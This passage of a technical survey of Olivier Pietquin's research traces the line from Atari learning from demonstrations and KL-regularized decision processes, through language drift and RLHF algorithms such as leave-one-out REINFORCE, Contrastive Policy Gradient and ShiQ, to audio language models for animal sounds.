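The first, $J_1$, is the squared gap between an action's value and a target like the one in fitted-Q. $J_{10}$ does the same with ten steps of recorded rewards before it falls back on an estimate, so a late reward affects the values of earlier states sooner. $J_{L2}$ penalises large network weights, to discourage the network from memorising a small set of examples. The link to Piot's earlier work is the margin loss:

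$$J_E(Q) = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $\ell(a)$ is 0 for the expert's action $a_E$ and 0.8 for every other action. If the expert's action has a value of 5 and another has 4.5, the loss is (4.5 + 0.8) − 5 = 0.3. The loss is 0 once the other action's value is at least 0.8 lower than the expert's.

Without this term, the network learns wrong values from the recordings. A human player never tries most actions in most situations, so the network's values for those actions are arbitrary. The target for $J_1$ uses the action with the highest value, which may be one the player never tried, and the error then spreads to earlier states. The Metz dialogue experiments had largely avoided this problem because their recorded system acted mostly at random.

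The program first trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. It then starts playing and learns from both its own experience and the demonstrations, which it keeps permanently. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, so the program can depart from the expert where it finds something better through its own experience.

Hester and colleagues tested the method on 42 Atari games. One person played each game between three and twelve times, which produced 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. They mainly compared the method with an improved DQN that had no demonstrations. Over the first million steps, the method scored higher in 41 of the 42 games, and the improved DQN took 83 million steps on average to catch up. The method eventually beat the player's best score in 14 games, while pure copying did worse than the player in every game.

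It also achieved the best published score in 11 games, but demonstrations may not fully explain those results. Earlier programs had counted every reward above 1 as 1, so in *Private Eye* a prize of 25,000 points counted the same as one of 10. Hester and colleagues used a logarithmic scale that kept the difference, and their program scored 40,908 in that game, against a previous best of 15,807. Their own DQN used the same scale, so scaling doesn't affect the comparison over the first million steps.

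In 2017, Vecerik, Pietquin, Piot and others extended the method to robot tasks with rare rewards. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018), the program requests demonstrations during training when it is uncertain, which saves the expert's time. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which Piot helped to build, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set without demonstrations.

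### The best policy under a KL penalty

A margin around the expert's actions keeps a program close to behaviour that people already trust. A KL penalty has a similar effect, but it measures distance from a whole reference policy rather than from a set of recorded choices. Pietquin and Geist worked on the theory of such penalties at Google Brain in Paris. They published *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* with Bruno Scherrer of Inria in 2019.

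Several successful algorithms already penalised policies for being too predictable or for changing too fast, each with its own justification. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) had brought some of them into one framework, for tasks scored by average reward. The 2019 theory covered discounted rewards and a wider class of penalties. In each state, it subtracts from the reward a penalty $\Omega(\pi)$ that depends on the action probabilities of the policy $\pi$. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this is equivalent to an ordinary decision process with the reward $r - \Omega(\pi)$, so the usual notion of value still applies.

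The main condition is that $\Omega$ is strongly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Each state then has exactly one best set of action probabilities, which changes smoothly with the estimated values. Without a penalty, a tiny change in the estimates can switch an action's probability from 0 to 1.

The KL penalty meets this condition, and for a single decision the best policy has a simple formula. Written out for one prompt, with $\pi(y)$ as the probability of answer $y$, the RLHF objective is

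$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Define a candidate policy, with a constant $Z$ that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \ln Z$. With this in place of $r(y)$, the reference policy cancels and the objective becomes

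$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probabilities are proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give two answers, worth 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the better answer with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the probability is $e^4/(e^4+1)$, or 98%. The penalty therefore lowers the expected reward, but the loss falls quickly as $\beta$ shrinks. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies the size of this loss in tasks with many steps.

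The reference policy matters as much as $\beta$. If the reference policy gives the better answer 1% of the time, the best policy gives it 3% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 36% at $\beta = 0.25$. If the reference policy never gives that answer, the best policy never gives it either, however high the reward. In a task with many steps, the same formula holds in each state, but an action value that includes future rewards and penalties replaces the reward.

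### Averaging out errors

The reference policy can stay fixed, or it can be the program's own policy from the previous round of training. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, including Pietquin and Geist, analysed the second case in *Leverage the Average* (2020). If $q_k$ is the estimate of the action values in round $k$, the formula gives $\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k\, e^{q_k/\beta}$. Applying it repeatedly from a uniform starting policy gives

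$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_0 + q_1 + \dots + q_k}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy therefore depends on the sum of all the estimates so far, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose action A is one point better than action B, but four successive estimates of its lead are 3, −1, 2 and 0. A program that uses only the latest estimate switches to B after the second one. A program with the KL penalty uses the running totals, which are 3, 2, 4 and 4, so A always remains the more probable choice.

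The paper's error bound reflects this averaging. Like the bound for shrinking the Bellman residual, it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than with its square. Averaging helps only if the errors vary from round to round. If every estimate for B is two points too high, their average is too.

*Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) obtains a similar effect with a small change to DQN. The method is named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. It makes the policy's probabilities proportional to $e^{q/\beta}$ and adds a fraction of $\beta \ln \pi(a \mid s)$ to the reward for each action. Since $\beta \ln \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $q(s,a)$ minus a constant for that state, the addition carries part of the old estimate into the new one. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.25$, the full term is about −0.005 for the better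 answer and −1.005 for the worse one, a difference equal to the original one-point lead. The method thus applies a KL penalty towards the previous policy without calculating it separately.

On Atari games, the modified DQN was competitive with more elaborate programs that learn the whole range of possible rewards. When the researchers added the same term to one of them, it beat Rainbow, a well-known combination of improvements to DQN.

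### From the theorems to language models

The theory typically assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. Researchers have since extended it to harder settings, such as tasks in which the program cannot observe the full state (*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, 2025).

The one-step formula applies to a language model because the number of possible answers up to any given length is finite. But $Z$ is impractical to calculate, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 pieces. The formula identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. The error bound in *Leverage the Average* also assumes that each new policy follows the formula exactly, whereas a neural network only approximates it, so the paper also includes experiments with networks.

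The theorems also take the reward as given. Suppose a reward model scores a bad answer one point too high. At $\beta = 0.25$, the best policy makes that answer about 55 times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be with the correct score. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is only 2.7, but an answer that really is one point better also gains only that factor.

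## Training language models on preferences at Google and Cohere, then studying animal sounds

Pietquin's early dialogue systems chose among actions such as "ask for the city", and a designer had already written the sentence for each action. Training could therefore change what a system asked, but not the quality of its language. Later systems used neural networks to compose their own sentences, and their language got worse when researchers trained them only to complete a task, a problem called language drift.

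### Language drift

A network typically learns English from human text and then practises a task with a second network. The task score doesn't require correct English, so the pair can settle on a private code. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which "Is it a cat?" became "is cat?" and "an old teaching" came to mean an old man. Such networks do badly with human partners, who don't know the code. Pietquin, then at Google Brain, was the fourth of the paper's five authors.

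They studied drift in a translation game. One network translates French picture captions into English, a second translates the English into German, and both train to improve the German. The captions exist in all three languages, so the researchers could score both the English and the German with BLEU, which rates out of 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The German score started at 15.7. Ordinary training raised it by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Freezing the first network protected the English, but the German score then rose by only 5.3 points.

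Their remedy, seeded iterated learning, works in rounds. A copy of the current network, called the teacher, trains briefly on the task. The teacher then translates a set of captions, and the original network, the student, learns to imitate those translations for a limited number of steps. The next teacher starts as a copy of the improved student. The idea comes from research on how languages pass between generations, where a learner who hears only a few examples picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones. With this method, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score stayed the same.

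Some evidence suggests that imitation works as a filter. After most rounds, a separate language model scored the student's English as more natural than the teacher's, and when the researchers stopped the rounds partway and went back to ordinary training, the English quickly got worse. The method still produced odd sentences around rare words. Later that year, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), with Pietquin again fourth of five authors, reported another weakness, which was that networks trained this way gave lower probabilities to text that people had written. The team addressed this by combining the method with a rival one that keeps training on human text throughout.

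The KL penalty in RLHF discourages the same kind of drift. Its reference policy usually stays fixed, whereas seeded iterated learning starts each round from a new student.

Pietquin also worked at Google on sources of reward for reinforcement learning. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues, with Pietquin 18th of 19 authors, rewarded summaries that a classifier labeled as following from the source text. He also co-authored *MusicRL* (2024), which used listeners' preferences to train a model that generates music.

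### Back to Basics

The usual algorithm for RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that PPO was needlessly complex for this purpose. Pietquin was the sixth of eight authors, all from Cohere or its research lab, Cohere For AI.

PPO treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. It keeps up to four large models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic, which predicts the final score of an unfinished answer. PPO can then judge a token by whether the predicted score rose or fell after it. This is less noisy than using the final score alone, but errors in the critic's predictions bias the training. PPO also clips its updates, so that training stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved far from its value when the policy generated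 the answer.

These precautions make sense for a program that starts with random behaviour, such as one learning an Atari game, because a single bad update can ruin the policy and the data it learns from next. Before RLHF begins, a language model can already write well and gives most of the probability to a few sensible tokens at each step, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected noise to do much less harm.

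Their tests supported this. PPO's reliance on the critic is adjustable, and the reward rose as they reduced it. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off slightly improved the results. The reward model scores only finished answers, so they also saw no need to treat each token as a separate action and could count the whole answer as one.

That leaves REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The policy generates an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training changes the network's parameters in the direction

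$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $R$ is the score minus the KL penalty, $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes the answer more probable, and the baseline $b$ is a typical reward. If every answer scored between 5 and 6, training without a baseline would raise the probability of every answer it tried, including the bad ones. With a baseline of 5.5, it would lower the probability of the worse ones. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the updates without changing their average, as long as the answers come from the current policy and the baseline doesn't depend on the answer it applies to.

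A simple baseline is the average of all rewards so far, but some prompts are harder than others. The leave-one-out version, which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, generates $k$ answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the rest:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Each good answer gets a weight of +0.67 because the other three average 1/3, and each bad answer gets −0.67 because the other three average 2/3. If all four had scored the same, every weight would be zero and the prompt would not change the policy. The average of the other answers replaces the critic, so there is one less large model to store and train, but the policy has to generate more answers.

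The experiments used two language models of about seven billion parameters, Pythia and Llama. The tasks were to summarise Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset, and to reply helpfully and harmlessly in conversation, using a dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 judged the outputs for 1,000 test prompts by comparing each with a reference summary or with the reply that people had preferred in the original data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won and, in the last column, the average length of the Llama replies in tokens.

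| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversation (Pythia) | Conversation (Llama) | Reply length (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 4 answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| Leave-one-out, 2 answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RAFT, 4 answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| REINFORCE, average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Token-by-token REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
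| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on people's comparisons without a reward model. RAFT generates several answers and trains the policy on only the highest-scoring one.

Leave-one-out with four answers beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. The 32-point gap is the least convincing, because PPO's replies there averaged 16.5 tokens, about a quarter as long as the leave-one-out replies. That suggests the PPO training run went wrong and the result understates what PPO can do. The 10-point gap on summaries is better evidence.

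The lead over RAFT with four answers was under a point on Llama, which could easily be chance with 1,000 prompts. But RAFT's reward fell much further when the researchers added random errors to the scores, because an error can change which answer scores highest and RAFT ignores all the others. Treating the whole answer as one action made little difference with Pythia, where the two versions of REINFORCE were within two points of each other. The main reason to prefer whole-answer training is therefore that it takes less computation.

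Ahmadian and colleagues did not ask people to judge the answers and did not study what happens when a policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model.

### The case for PPO and current practice

PPO's precautions are more useful when the policy learns from answers that an older version of it generated. Clipping was rarely active in the *Back to Basics* experiments because the policy changed little between generating answers and learning from them. Cao, Yuan and Xie write in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) that developers now routinely train language models on older answers, partly because generating new ones after every update takes a lot of computation. The clipping rate may not stay low in that setting. A critic may also be worth training for long tasks that give rewards along the way, which *Back to Basics* did not test.

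Much recent work has dropped the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in early 2024, compares each answer's score with the average score of its group. In the example above the average is 0.5, so the weights before rescaling are +0.5 and −0.5, three quarters of the leave-one-out weights. The original version then divides these weights by the spread of the scores, and it keeps PPO's clipping. GRPO appeared a few weeks before *Back to Basics*, so it did not come from the Cohere paper.

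Cao and colleagues describe GRPO as empirically successful and cite *Back to Basics* on the wide use of policy gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO. Their description of GRPO supports the view that a critic is often unnecessary more than it supports the view that clipping is often unnecessary. Their paper is theoretical and does not count how many companies use each algorithm.

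### Learning from answers already collected

REINFORCE needs new answers from the current policy after each update, and generating them takes a lot of computation. In Metz, Pietquin's group had avoided collecting new dialogues after each update by learning from recorded ones. At Cohere he worked on batch learning again, this time for language models.

Importance sampling, the standard correction for old answers, multiplies each update by the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. This ratio can quickly become extreme as answers get longer. If the current policy makes each token only 10% more probable, a 100-token answer gets a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. The ratio is also unknown if a person wrote the answer.

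Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, found a way to do without the ratio. Pietquin was the tenth of eleven authors and Geist the last. Their method takes two answers to the same prompt, from any source, with a score for each. It first subtracts the KL cost from each score:

$$R_\beta(y) = R(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

It then uses each answer as the baseline for the other, which gives the update

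$$\big(R_\beta(y) - R_\beta(y')\big)\big(\nabla \ln \pi(y) - \nabla \ln \pi(y')\big)$$

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why this works. Under that policy, $R_\beta(y)$ equals $\beta \ln Z$ for every answer, so the difference between any two answers is zero and training stops, no matter who wrote them. Take the earlier case of two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta = 0.25$. At the start, $R_\beta$ is 1 for the better answer and 0 for the worse, so training raises the probability of the better one. The best policy gives the better answer 98% of the time. The KL term then subtracts about 0.17 from that answer's reward and adds about 0.83 to the reward of the worse answer, which has become rarer than under the reference policy, so both have an $R_\beta$ of about 0.83.

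With two new answers from the current policy, the update is the same as leave-one-out. It also matches the alternative to DPO that Piot and his colleagues proposed in 2023, if the scores record only which answer won. The proof requires the collected answers to cover everything the reference policy might write. No real dataset does, so the old objection to recorded dialogues still applies.

In 2026 Cao and colleagues found that this choice of baseline is nearly necessary for a broad class of updates that use old answers under a KL penalty. Training stays at the best policy only if the update uses importance weights for the whole answer or if its baseline at that policy equals the same constant, $\beta \ln Z$. An average over the group provides this baseline, so their result also helps explain why a variant of GRPO can work on old data.

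Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a fixed set of answer pairs. The method reached a higher reward than DPO or Piot's alternative, with each at its best setting of $\beta$. The same reward model provided the scores for both training and evaluation, and its rankings had matched people's on only 73% of held-out comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that the method can raise a given score, but not that people would prefer the summaries.

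Contrastive Policy Gradient gives each answer one score, which loses information when rewards arrive at known points, such as when a program can check each step of an assistant's task. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) therefore went back to the Bellman equation and learned a value for each point in the answer. Pietquin, who did this work at Cohere, was the eighth of eleven authors, and Geist was again last.

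A separate network for these values would bring back the cost that *Back to Basics* had removed. ShiQ stores them in the policy itself. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 5 and 4. The overall level of the logits doesn't affect the model's choices, so ShiQ can use it to represent a value. With $\ell(s,a)$ as the logit of token $a$ after text $s$, the level is

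$$v_\ell(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}$$

Without discounting, the best policy satisfies, at every position $t$ in the answer,

$$\beta\big(v_\ell(s_t) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)\big) = \sum_{k \ge t}\Big(r_k - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the future reward minus the KL penalty for the remaining tokens. ShiQ trains the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Because the value provides the baseline, ShiQ can learn from single answers instead of pairs.

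Two other details make this practical. ShiQ measures the level against the reference model's, so a model with no rewards to learn from doesn't change. Otherwise, training would first correct the levels and could disturb good answers in the process. The equation also adds up all the remaining rewards at once, which speeds up learning from a final reward, as the ten-step loss did for Atari games.

Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model must call the right software functions over several turns of conversation. A seven-billion-parameter Cohere model trained with ShiQ earned more reward than one trained with Contrastive Policy Gradient or a multi-turn version of DPO. On tasks with a single reply and a single score, ShiQ did about as well as Contrastive Policy Gradient.

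ShiQ did better when it was given information about which turn had earned each reward. This is consistent with *Back to Basics*, which claimed only that the steps within an answer don't matter when the reward comes at the end. The other methods did not use that information, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the algorithm from that of the extra detail. ShiQ also assumes a reliable reward model, which the paper acknowledges is rare in practice.

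*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), with Pietquin as fourth of five authors, presents a method for training a model to improve a given answer and, at the same time, to write answers that leave little to improve. After training on Reddit posts, the model summarised news articles, revising each summary five times. An AI judge preferred the results to human-written summaries 90% of the time, 15 percentage points more often than with DPO.

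A limited web search for interviews found no public statement by Pietquin on RLHF, AI safety or AI risk. The search did not cover talks, social media posts or French-language sources.

### Animal sounds

At the Earth Species Project, Pietquin works on recordings that have few human labels. Researchers may have thousands of hours of sound from a forest and need to find the calls, identify the species and work out what the animals were doing. They have usually needed a separate program for each task, trained on examples labelled by an expert.

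*NatureLM-audio* (2024), by Robinson, Miron and colleagues, including Pietquin, introduced a single model for many such tasks. A user gives it a recording and a question in ordinary language, such as which species is calling, and it answers in text. The model combines BEATs, a network that converts sound into numerical features, with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

The model learns from recordings paired with text rather than from rewards. Labelled animal recordings are scarce, so the researchers added speech and music to the training data. They report that the model applied what it learned from these to animal sounds. This is plausible because pitch, rhythm and the number of voices matter in all three.

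They also built a benchmark, BEANS-Zero, to test the model on tasks and species that were not in its training data. In one test, the model has to name species whose calls were not in its training recordings. An ordinary classifier can't do this because it can choose only among the labels it was trained on. A language model can produce any name, and it may have learned about these species from text. NatureLM-audio scored higher than any earlier model on this test and on several other tasks, but this doesn't show that it is accurate enough to survey wildlife without an expert checking its answers.

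*BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026) describes version 1.1 of the model, which keeps the same design but accepts longer recordings and several files at once. It was also trained on additional recordings.

Pietquin's own papers from 2026 include *BAGEL*, which tests what language models know about animals.
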